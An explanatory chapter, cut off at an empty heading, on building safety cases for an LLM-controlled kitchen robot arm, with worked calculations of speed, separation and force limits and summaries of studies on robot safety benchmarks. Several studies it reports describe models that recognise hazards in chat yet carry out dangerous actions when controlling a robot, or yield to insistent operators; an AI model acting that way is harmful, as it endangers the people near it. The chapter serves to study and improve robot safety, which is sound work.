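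For some dangers, an engineer can calculate a ceiling without any trials. Throwing is missing from the counter arm's profile, which leaves open whether the arm could throw a mug at someone. But its tool can't move faster than v = 1.5 m/s. If the gripper lets go at a height h of 1.5 m above the floor, the mug can travel a horizontal distance of at most

R = (v/g) √(v² + 2gh) ≈ 0.86 m

before it lands, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This limit holds for every language model, tool and amount of practice, which is what a formal inability argument needs. It assumes that the speed cap works and that the object leaves no faster than the tool is moving. A wet bar of soap shooting out of the gripper's fingers could break the second assumption, so the engineer would still have to test that.

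## Building a safety case from the specification

The calculation that limits the counter arm's throw to 0.86 m deals with one danger. An assessor must judge whether this limit, together with the force limits, separation distance, proof, monitor and list of skills, makes the arm safe enough. Engineers often organise this judgement as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), and assessors assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

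### The parts of the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents a safety case as a diagram. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | What it contains | Example for the counter arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A claim | The arm stops before a person reaches it |
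| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about each limit on the arm |
| Context | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its terms | A home kitchen with the lights on |
| Assumption | A statement that the authors deliberately leave unsupported | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy | ISO 10218-2 uses this separation formula |
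| Solution | A reference to evidence | The record of the stopping-time test |

Arrows lead from each goal to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. If G₁ to Gₙ are the goals directly below the top goal G₀, and A stands for all the assumptions, the diagram asserts that

(G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ) ∧ A ⇒ G₀.

The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. For example, an engineer can't argue that the person detector is reliable because the arm will never hit anyone, and that the arm will never hit anyone because the detector is reliable. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the goal it is attached to, so one near the top can matter more than many test reports at the bottom.

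The working group points out that using GSN does not make an argument true. Buhl and colleagues report that critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. They draw on a 2009 analysis of the crash of a Nimrod MR2, a British military aircraft. That analysis proposed risk cases so that evaluators would concentrate on possible failures. For the counter arm, the experts would look for hazards its maker had overlooked, such as the toddler, the skewer and the greasy lens.

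### From intended use to remaining risk

Engineers should do most of the work before they draw the diagram. They define the intended use, identify the hazards, estimate the risks, choose measures to reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of York's method for doing this with autonomous systems. The method has eight stages, and engineers go back to earlier ones whenever they learn something new.

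The definition of intended use has to be detailed enough to reveal differences that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose specification lists walls but not their material, which matters because a laser rangefinder may fail to detect a translucent wall. They also recommend listing children and adults separately. In the counter arm's kitchen, a toddler's head may be at worktop height, where an adult's hand would be.

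To find hazards, the engineer goes through each decision the robot makes and compares the real situation with what the robot has detected. The table shows this comparison for the counter arm's decision about whether to keep moving.

| Person close to the arm | Arm detects a person | Arm's action | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Continues at full speed | Possible collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Safe, unless it spills something hot |
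| Yes | No | Continues at full speed | Possible collision |
| No | Yes | Stops | Delay, possible spill |

Two rows end in a possible collision, but Hawkins and colleagues would treat them as one hazardous scenario, in which a person is close and the arm continues at full speed. The missed detection is only one possible cause, so a safety requirement based on the scenario also covers a language model that ignores someone the camera has detected.

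The risk depends on who is nearby as well as on what the arm does. Hawkins and colleagues note that a robot might bruise an adult in a collision that would break a small child's bones. Clymer and colleagues describe a risk matrix from aviation, with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. The more severe an outcome is, the less likely it must be for the risk to be acceptable.

When choosing measures, the engineer first writes requirements for the whole robot, such as "the arm shall stop before a person reaches it". The engineer then divides them among the camera, controller and brakes, much as the assume-guarantee contracts divided the reaction time. The engineer must also examine the finished design for new dangers, because a robot that meets every requirement can still do harm in other ways.

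One method for this is to apply a list of guidewords to each component. For the counter arm's person detector, "less" could mean detecting one person when two are present, "part of" could mean detecting a torso but not the outstretched hand, and "intermittent" could mean losing someone for a few camera images. Hawkins and colleagues don't include "late" in their examples for a perception component, but the engineer should add it.

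Hawkins and colleagues also require a plan for conditions outside the intended use, such as a power cut that turns off the kitchen lights. Handing control to a person may be too slow. They cite experiments where drivers took around 35 seconds to regain stable steering after taking over from an automated car. The adult supervising the counter arm may be in another room, so the arm needs a safe response of its own.

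The last step requires a definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues leave to others. They describe a UK consultation that offered three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. No standard won a majority. Whoever assesses the counter arm will also have to choose a standard, and the household will bear the risk if that choice is wrong.

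### The inability argument

A safety case can argue that a system won't do something harmful or that it can't. Clymer and colleagues call the second kind an inability argument. They developed it for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and it has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning testers who look for ways to cause harm, has identified how the system or its users could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
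2. The red team has designed safer "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training to help it succeed.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do the proxy tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
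6. The red team is good enough, compared with the users and the system itself, at finding harmful plans.

Suppose the maker of the counter arm wanted to argue that its language model could not deliberately scald someone. A red team might ask the model to pour cold water over a moving dummy hand, and train it on recordings of people doing this by remote control. If the model still failed, that would support the third premise.

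The fourth premise is harder to support. Clymer and colleagues warn that a system might be able to succeed by a method the training examples don't show, or that the training itself might fail. The sixth is difficult because no red team thinks of everything. Clymer and colleagues suggest adding a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the task. The counter arm could never pass this test, because its job requires it to pour into a cup. They similarly expect inability arguments to stop working for very capable AI systems, because systems useful enough to do much of people's work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

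The argument must also hold without any restrictions on the system. Clymer and colleagues compare an infant, who couldn't steal a diamond under any circumstances, with a robber who can't steal it because he is in jail. An argument that relies on restrictions, such as the jail, is a control argument. By this definition, the counter arm's speed cap and skill list support a control argument, because the arm could do more without them.

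*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within a broader classification of claims. "Control-based" claims depend on imposed limits, such as blocking access to a network or allowing only approved tools. "Intrinsic" claims depend on the model itself, such as its knowledge or refusal training. If a separate filter produces the refusal, the claim is control-based.

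The scheme is meant for AI systems in general and has no separate category for a robot's body. Motor power fits best among the imposed limits because it is a design choice, but it is much harder to change than a list of approved tools.

| Limit on the counter arm | Type in the scheme | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The language model may call only five skills | Imposed | An edit to the software |
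| The tool moves at no more than 1.5 m/s | Imposed | A controller fault or a changed setting |
| The motors can deliver only so much power | Imposed, by the choice of motor | Stronger motors |
| The language model doesn't know how to do something | Intrinsic | A new model, or instructions from a user |
| The language model refuses to do something | Intrinsic | A new model, or a differently worded request |

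For safety, how easily a limit can disappear matters more than whether it is intrinsic or imposed. An inability that comes from the robot's mass, reach and motor power can be firmer than any inability of a chatbot, because those properties limit what any plan can do. The red team doesn't have to find the cleverest way to swing the arm, and fine-tuning can't make the motors stronger. The fifth premise then depends on whether someone changes the hardware, which an inspector can check.

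For example, suppose the counter arm's motors can deliver at most P = 100 W. In a horizontal swing lasting t = 0.5 s, they can add at most Pt = 50 J of kinetic energy. With an effective mass m of 10 kg, the tool's speed is therefore at most

v = √(2Pt/m) = √(2 × 100 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 3.2 m/s.

No software could make the arm move faster than this, but it is about five times the speed limit for contact with someone's chest, which is 0.63 m/s. Keeping the same swing below that limit by motor power alone would require motors of about 4 W. Even ignoring the arm's own weight, such motors could lift a 2 kg load at only 0.2 m/s. The counter arm therefore has to rely on its speed cap, which is much lower than the physical limit but depends on a working controller.

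A claim that a robot can't do something is no more secure than the same claim about a chatbot if it depends on the limits of the model's reasoning. Claiming that the language model could never work out how to trap a hand against the worktop requires all six premises, and a new model may invalidate the evidence. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra unfolded a T-shirt after earlier systems had failed 143 times. Lee and colleagues add that companies often build on models that another company maintains and may update outside their control. The counter arm's maker might learn of an update only after the arm had started to behave differently.

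### The counter arm's case

The top claim is that the counter arm is acceptably safe for fetching, pouring and tidying in a home kitchen. The context is that the lights are on, loads weigh no more than 2 kg and an adult is at home. "Acceptably safe" means that contact with the arm may hurt briefly but causes no injury, and the arm scalds nobody.

To support this claim, the engineer gives the arm two speed limits. It may move at up to 1.5 m/s while nobody is within 1.25 m, which is the calculated separation of 1.23 m rounded up. If someone comes closer, it stops. Once a person restarts it, it moves at no more than 0.1 m/s until everyone has left the zone. This speed is below the limits for a free face and a trapped hand, but above the 0.08 m/s limit for a trapped face.

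| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact force | In slow mode, contact stays below the force limits | Speed-limit calculation; force measurements in the worst poses | The load is blunt; nobody moves into the arm or has their face trapped |
| Separation | In fast mode, the arm stops before a person reaches it | Separation calculation; stopping-time test | Reaction takes 0.1 s; people walk at up to 1.6 m/s; the detector misses nobody |
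| Proved stop | The controller calls stop() within 0.03 s of personDetected | Model check, including a check that time cannot halt | The program matches the model; the detector and brakes meet their own deadlines |
| Present ability | The arm leaves fast mode if its error in locating people exceeds 0.1 m, and withdraws skills it can no longer perform well | Marker test; trials with simulated faults | The monitor measures every ability that matters |
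| Permitted skills | The language model can move the arm only through five skills, under their contracts | Software inspection; attempts to make forbidden calls | The model has no other route to the motors; the sensors report the scene correctly |

The five claims depend on each other, although the table makes them look like separate layers of protection. The separation claim depends on the proved stop, because the arm can't brake in time if the controller calls stop() late. It also depends on the present-ability claim, because the separation distance allows for a position error of only 0.1 m. In GSN, the engineer would therefore draw arrows from the separation claim to the stop claim and the present-ability claim.

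Several claims also rely on the same person detector. Suppose the arm had two protections that each failed in one approach out of 1,000. If they failed independently, both would fail together once in a million approaches, or about once in 270 years at ten approaches a day. If both failed whenever the detector missed someone, they would fail together about once every 100 days.

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends placing a "governor", in effect a runtime monitor, between a machine-learning component and the motors. The counter arm's controller acts as a governor for the language model's commands, but it would need a second kind of sensor to check the person detector.

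The white paper also recommends combining formal proof, simulation and physical tests, because each can reveal errors that the others miss. For the counter arm, the most important physical test would be to roll a dummy towards the moving arm and measure the time between the dummy entering the zone and the brakes engaging. Without that test, the reaction time of 0.1 s is only the sum of three components' deadlines.

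### When the reaction time is wrong

Suppose the true reaction time is 0.3 s, a delay that ordinary camera software could cause. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that uses a camera and a neural network to keep people and a robot arm apart. It records 30 images a second and discards any detection with a confidence below 80%. If the counter arm used the same settings and discarded its detections of someone in six consecutive images, it would react 0.2 s later. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on their method as a robot's only safety system.

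With the longer reaction time, the person walks further before the arm has stopped, and the arm moves further before it starts to brake:

S_p = 1.6 × (0.3 + 0.3) + 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.225 + 0.21 ≈ 1.85 m,

where 0.225 m is the braking distance and 0.21 m covers the intrusion distance and the two position errors. The monitor still triggers at 1.25 m, about 0.6 m too late.

In the worst case, the sensor terms reduce the 1.25 m by 0.21 m, leaving an actual gap of 1.04 m. The person and the arm approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so they close 0.93 m of that gap before braking begins. They collide about 0.04 s later, while the arm is still moving at 1.3 m/s and the person is walking toward it at 1.6 m/s. The spring model from ISO 10218 gives a force of about 1,300 N on the chest, more than four times the limit.

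The separation claim is therefore false. Its margin was already very small, because rounding 1.23 m up to 1.25 m allowed for only about 8 ms of extra delay. A more cautious estimate of the position error would also have exceeded it. When Wang and colleagues repeated their camera calibration, the results had a standard deviation of 5 cm, so they add 10 cm to a position for 95% confidence and 15 cm for 99.7%. Using 15 cm instead of 10 cm would have raised the counter arm's original separation distance to about 1.28 m.

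The force claim may still hold. The 0.1 m/s limit applies throughout slow mode, and the force in a collision at that speed doesn't depend on how quickly the arm reacts. But the claim doesn't cover the collision above, because the arm was still in fast mode. Even if the engineer had limited the arm to 0.1 m/s at all times, the claim wouldn't have covered this collision, because it applies only if nobody moves into the arm. By the same spring model, a person who walked into the slow arm at 1.6 m/s would still take a force of about 760 N on the chest, well above the 280 N limit.

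Whether the proof still applies depends on where the delay occurs. If the detector is slow, the controller still calls stop() within 0.03 s of personDetected, as proved, but personDetected arrives too late. If the controller's program is slow, the proof is correct for the model but not for the program. In both cases, running the model checker again would find nothing wrong. In *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu give guidance on verifying safety controllers for factory robots, and state that their results likewise assume that the sensors are dependable, that operators behave reasonably and that the robot responds to a stop signal within milliseconds.

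The monitor of present abilities doesn't detect the problem either. It measures how accurately the arm locates a marker, and a position reading that arrives late can still be accurate. The claim about withdrawing skills fails because it rests on the false assumption that the monitor measured every ability that mattered. If the engineer added reaction time to the monitor, the level for reaction time would be 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, and the arm could leave fast mode before anyone got hurt.

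The list of five skills is unaffected, but one of the contracts may fail. The contract for "pour" requires everyone to be at least 2 m from the cup, based on a detection that is at most 0.1 s old. If the detection is 0.3 s old, the distance has to be

1.6 × (1 + 0.3) + 0.21 ≈ 2.29 m.

Someone who was 2 m away could reach the cup almost 0.2 s before the teapot was upright again. If the delay is in the brakes instead, the detection is no older than before and the 2 m distance is still enough.

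The top claim no longer has adequate support. The arm won't necessarily injure the next person who walks up to it, since most people won't approach at full walking pace just as it swings towards them, but the case was supposed to cover those who do. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking safety cases after approval and revoke a certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the case behind it.

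The engineer could restore the separation claim by setting the monitor to at least 1.85 m, or by lowering the top speed. At 0.8 m/s the arm needs only 0.16 s to brake, and the required separation is

1.6 × (0.3 + 0.16) + 0.8 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.21 = 1.25 m,

which matches the existing setting but leaves no margin. Either change would leave the contract for "pour" to correct separately. An engineer is less likely to overlook it if the safety case records which claims use each figure, so that a search for "reaction time" finds them all.

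Even the corrected case would rest on two assumptions that it can't establish. The first is that all serious harm lies outside the limits. The five claims concern whether the arm stays within its limits, which people chose from a list of hazards that may be incomplete. The GSN standard's example of an assumption is that all credible hazards "have been identified". The second is that the specification is true of the robot in use. The engineer measured the stopping time on one arm on one afternoon, and the assurance activities that Hawkins and colleagues describe end before the robot goes into service.

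## Whether harm can be done inside the stated limits

The counter arm's safety case assumes that the arm can't do serious harm while it stays within its limits. Some engineers think this is nearly true, because a slow, weak arm can't break anyone's bones, whatever its language model decides. Critics reply that a general-purpose robot can do harm even when it moves slowly and gently. It might bring someone the wrong medicine, leave boiling water beside a toddler, or put away a walking frame that someone needs to reach the bathroom.

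### Action, decision and human-centred safety

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety means the robot's movements stay within physical limits, such as those on force and collisions. Decision safety means an action is appropriate in its context, and one of the paper's examples is that a soft toy must not go on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means the people around the robot find its behaviour predictable, understandable and trustworthy.

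| Kind of safety | How the counter arm could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Action | It hits someone's hand at 1.5 m/s |
| Decision | It gently hands a cup of very hot tea to a four-year-old |
| Human-centred | It starts moving without warning, and a startled person knocks over the teapot |

Limits on force, speed and distance address only the first row. Kim and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on one trained model for all three. Such a model will be used in situations unlike its training data, and recordings of real robots contain few catastrophic failures to train it on. When it makes a mistake, no separate check stops the decision before it reaches the motors.

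A single external layer doesn't solve the problem either. A filter on movements can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, while a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose separate monitors, a decision gate to screen plans, and an action gate to limit the commands that reach the motors.

In the main example, a child walks towards a robot that is carrying a hot pan. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitor instead tells the action gate to keep a larger zone clear, 1.0 m around the child, although 0.3 m would be enough to avoid a collision. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

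Kim and colleagues make an argument and report no experiment. Their argument shows that one model can't guarantee safety, but not that separate gates are necessary, since a good model might still injure fewer people than a badly designed set of gates. They also accept that a decision gate built on a language model may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the planner it checks.

Experiments give some support to their doubts about a single model. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes tests of vision-language-action models, which output only movements and so can't refuse in words. Before robot training, a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly using the models' internal activity. After robot training, the classifier was much less accurate, especially when the instruction only implied the harm.

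### Harmful commands in writing

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether language models would approve harmful commands for a robot. They gave 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot in the prompt that it controlled a robot with arms, would receive accurate text descriptions of the scene and could talk to people. The chatbot then rated how feasible each task was. In a second version of the prompt, it also rated each task as acceptable or unacceptable.

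| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Impossible tasks rated feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Taking away people's mobility aids without permission was the only harmful task that all four chatbots approved. A robot could do this without exceeding any force limit, but Azeem and colleagues note that many wheelchair users compare breaking their wheelchair to breaking their legs.

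Whether the chatbots accepted a task depended heavily on its wording. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Some descriptions are ambiguous. In one task, the robot shows someone a photo and says everything will be safe if they hand over $200. This is probably blackmail in an office but might be a sale in an art gallery, and a list of forbidden words would not distinguish the two.

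Azeem and colleagues call a model unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would ground an aircraft after one critical part failed. By that standard, all four models failed. The study can't provide reliable failure rates, because each model answered each version of the prompt only once. Lindahl (2025) reports that the researchers want independent safety certification, with standards at least as high as those for a new medical device.

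These chatbots are now three years old, and none of them moved a robot. They also received accurate scene descriptions, so they didn't have to spot hazards in camera images. A developer choosing a model today needs results from newer models, including some tested on carrying out actions.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of safety questions for models that control robots. It also tested "constitutions", which are plain-language rules of behaviour that developers put in a model's prompt. Automatic amendments to one constitution raised its ASIMOV score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

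The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, directly tests whether a model can judge the consequences of an action. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on a real injury report, in which a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model receives a description of the scene and a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother. It then selects the most likely injury, its severity, and whether the action would eliminate, reduce or increase the risk, or have no effect.

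Other questions in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, concern the robot's own limits. For instance, the model is told that each arm can carry 10 kg and has to point to the objects the robot may lift. In the video questions, it has to find the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury. Jindal and colleagues want to test common sense, such as knowing that a hot cup of coffee should not go to a child.

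Safety scores have risen with each release. Google's ER 1.6, a reasoning model released in April 2026, improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on videos, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that its July successor, ER 2, outperformed ER 1.6 and other companies' leading models on two benchmarks, which measure how well a model obeys stated physical constraints and how well it detects people nearby. These results are weaker evidence that ER 2 can foresee the consequences of a harmless-sounding request.

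A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing what a decision gate has to do. Parada says it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

Google DeepMind does not claim that good judgement in the model is enough. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. In the model card for ER 2, the company tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot that hands out tea and tablets at home could well fit that description.

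### From judging a hazard to acting on it

A model can describe a hazard correctly and still carry out the dangerous action. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 91 simulated household scenes. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the robot had to refuse. Each model judged whether the instructions were risky and, in separate runs, received the same instructions while controlling the robot arm.

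| Model | Instructions judged risky | Episodes refused as unsafe | Episodes that ended in harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |

The twelve models in the study did worst on poisoning tasks, which involved putting a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models refused in 6.7% of episodes and caused harm in 61.1%. In one episode, Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It avoided a collision (action safety) but overlooked the danger of leaving the medicine there.

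The study took place in a simulator, so "harm" means that the objects reached a dangerous arrangement. The researchers chose the scenes for their hazards, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would poison someone. The gap between judging and acting is better supported, because the models judged the same instructions they later carried out. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Adding a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

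Models behave similarly with real hardware. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave six models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 72% of the requests in text but only 18% of 612 trials in which they chose gripper positions for a real two-armed robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its real trials. The models complied with the burner task in 174 real runs without once mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability, although they cite these dangers in text. Each task had only one wording, so small changes to the wording could shift the exact percentages.

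*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven hazards in settings that ranged from a chat question to control of a simulated arm. Every setting supplied the same information about the hazard. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, but the increase came from the three open-weight models. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and GPT-6 Astra's rate stayed at or below 10% in every setting.

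This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that every model they tested refused less once it controlled a robot. The control interface may be one reason, since Alt's models called ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and could speak to the operator. The tasks and scoring also differed, and neither study isolates the cause. The counter arm's interface is more like Alt's, which is mildly reassuring if its maker uses one of the better closed models. But children can be very insistent, and Alt also found that models gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

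Results from written commands apply only partly to robots. The newest models recognise most of the hazards when asked about them, so the counts from 2023 are out of date. But a written test can make a model look much safer than it will be when it controls a robot.

### A hot cup for a four-year-old

Suppose an adult makes tea with the kettle and leaves a full cup on the worktop. The counter arm has stopped because people are nearby, and the adult restarts it in slow mode before going to answer the door. A four-year-old says, "Can I have that cup?" The language model calls "pick" and then "hand over".

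| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Load | The cup and 250 ml of tea weigh about 0.6 kg, and the limit is 2 kg |
| Speed | The tool moves at 0.1 m/s, the limit for slow mode |
| Force | A collision with the child's free hand would produce about 20 N, and the adult limit is 280 N |
| Distance | Slow mode permits the arm to work beside people |
| Skills | Both calls are on the list, and the gripper is empty before the first and full before the second |
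| Rule on filled cups | The rule covers only cups that the arm filled, and an adult filled this one |

Every check passes, and the child gets a cup of very hot tea. The force limit can't prevent this because the danger doesn't come from the arm's movement. At 0.1 m/s the arm has about 0.05 J of kinetic energy. If the tea is at 80 °C, it would release

0.25 × 4,186 × (80 − 37) ≈ 45,000 J

in cooling to body temperature. Only part of that heat would reach the child's skin in a spill, but none of the arm's limits restricts it. The larger clearance that Kim and colleagues propose for hot objects doesn't help either, since a hand-over has to bring the cup to the person.

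An engineer could add a temperature sensor and program the arm not to hand over anything above, say, 50 °C. This would work if the sensor measured the tea, but an infrared sensor aimed at the side of an insulated mug would measure a cool surface, and a lid would hide the liquid. The engineer would therefore have to mount the sensor above the cup, test it with different materials, and block hand-overs when the reading was doubtful. The rule would also deny hot tea to adults who wanted it and could hold it safely.

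A second option is to record who is asking and forbid the arm from handing a full cup to a child. The software would then have to tell children from adults in the camera images. If a child asked for a full cup twice a day and the software mistook the child for an adult once in 100 times, the arm would hand over the cup about seven times a year. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, so the error rate could be highest for children, whom the rule is meant to protect.

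A child-or-adult category also does not record whether an adult's hands shake. The household could register that person's condition, though this would reduce their privacy. Azeem and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave people described as blind, mute or paralysed low trust ratings as collaborators, so the engineer should give such information only to the program that checks the rules, not to the language model.

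The existing rule on "pour" doesn't apply, because the arm poured nothing. The engineer could add a broader rule on "hand over":

G ( handOver(c) → empty(c) ),

which means that the arm may hand over only empty cups. It can estimate from its motor torques whether a known cup is empty, so this needs no new sensor, though someone would have to test the estimate with every cup on the list. The cost is that the arm could no longer hand a glass of water to someone who has trouble reaching the worktop. An exception for cold water would reintroduce the problem of telling hot from cold.

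The ban on full cups is probably the best choice for a first version of the arm, since it doesn't depend on recognising a child or measuring the tea. But even all three measures together wouldn't prevent other harms that the arm could do while moving gently.

| Added specification | Hot tea for a child | Hot tea for an adult with a tremor | Medicine left near a child | Walking stick moved out of reach |
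| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature limit | Prevents it if the reading is right | Prevents it if the reading is right | No effect | No effect |
| No full cups for children | Prevents it if the camera recognises the child | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| No full cups for anyone | Prevents it if the load estimate is right | Prevents it if the load estimate is right | No effect | No effect |

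*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off between safeguards that cover many situations with weak enforcement and safeguards that enforce a limit strongly over a narrow range. The language model's judgement is the first kind, and the counter arm's speed cap is the second. The paper also points out that harm can build up through steps that each look acceptable. If someone asks the arm for two painkillers every hour, each hand-over may be fine, but by evening the total could be an overdose.

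The strongest reply from supporters of physical limits is to restrict what the robot can reach. If the household locks up its medicines and keeps the kettle and hot drinks away from the counter arm, the arm can't hand them to anyone, even if its software can't recognise the danger. This works well for an arm fixed to a worktop, but less well for a robot that people buy to fetch things, such as HomeBody's humanoid with its medicine drawer. Physical limits therefore prevent a larger share of serious harm when the robot can reach fewer dangerous objects.

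### Sorting injuries by whether a limit failed

Neither side has so far relied on counts of real injuries. The force limits come from measurements of pain, and the benchmarks use hazards that researchers selected. Injury records from robots in use could settle the dispute if investigators recorded for each serious injury whether the robot had breached a stated limit.

Even a few dozen cases would be informative. If 30 independent serious injuries all involved a breach of the limits, investigators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such injuries happen inside the limits. Supporters of physical limits would then be largely right for that kind of robot. If 12 of the 30 happened inside the limits, the true share would probably lie between 25% and 58%, and tighter limits on force and speed would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

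Investigators would have to sort the cases by what the robot physically did. If the counter arm reacted more slowly than its specification states, its controller could log a stop at the correct distance even though the arm hit someone too hard. Anyone relying on that log would wrongly conclude that the injury happened within the stated limits.

Gentle harms are also much harder to trace to a robot than a finger broken in its gripper. The injury report about the three-year-old with the pill is coded "poisoning". If a robot had left the pill case within his reach an hour earlier, the hospital might have recorded the same code without mentioning the robot. Ordinary accident reports would therefore make physical limits look more complete than they are, unless investigators also compared hospital records with what the robot had picked up, moved and handed over in the hours before.

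The records would also have to come from the right kind of robot. A factory arm that handles the same metal parts all day has little opportunity to give anyone the wrong medicine. A good injury record would be evidence for physical limits in factories, but it would not settle whether such limits are enough for a robot in a family kitchen.

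## Whether a specification stays true, and who checks it

Investigators need accurate figures for a robot on the day of an accident to sort injuries by whether the robot broke its limits. The counter arm's data sheet gives its figures for the day it left the factory. An assessor who relies on them a year later assumes that the maker measured them fairly and that nothing important has changed since.

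### How the counter arm's figures become false

A figure can be true when the maker writes it down and false a year later, without anyone having lied.

| Change | Figures it can make false | Figures it leaves alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wear | Stopping time; error in the arm's own position; error in a person's position, if the camera works loose | Mass, list of skills |
| New gripper | Mass, payload, top speed of the tool, error in the arm's own position, contact limits that depend on the gripper's shape | Reaction time, list of skills |
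| Software update | Reaction time, intrusion distance, error in a person's position, rate of missed people; top speed, if the update resets the cap | Mass |
| Replaced language model | Rate of wrong choices | All sensory and mechanical figures |
| Skills the arm writes for itself | List of skills, and the rules that refer to it | Mass, stopping time, speed cap |

Suppose the brakes wear until the arm takes 0.4 s to stop. The required separation is then

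1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 0.15 + ½ × 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.21 = 1.46 m,

but the arm still waits until someone is 1.25 m away before it reacts.

A new gripper can make even an enforced limit false. The controller calculates the tool's speed from the joint speeds and a stored tool length. If someone fits fingers that are 0.15 m longer and doesn't update that length, a swing about a joint 0.8 m from the old fingertips moves the new ones at up to

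1.5 × 0.95 / 0.8 ≈ 1.78 m/s.

The speed cap works as designed but uses the wrong arm length. The fingertips are also 0.15 m closer to people than the controller calculates. Together these errors raise the required separation to about 1.45 m, even if the brakes stop the longer arm as quickly as the shorter one.

Rules that engineers wrote for the old list of skills may not cover skills that the arm writes for itself. The rule on filled cups mentions only "pour" and "hand over". If the model writes a skill called "slide", the arm could push a full cup to the edge of the worktop, within a toddler's reach, without breaking that rule. The engineer therefore has to recheck the old rules as well as the new skill.

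### Makers and independent testers

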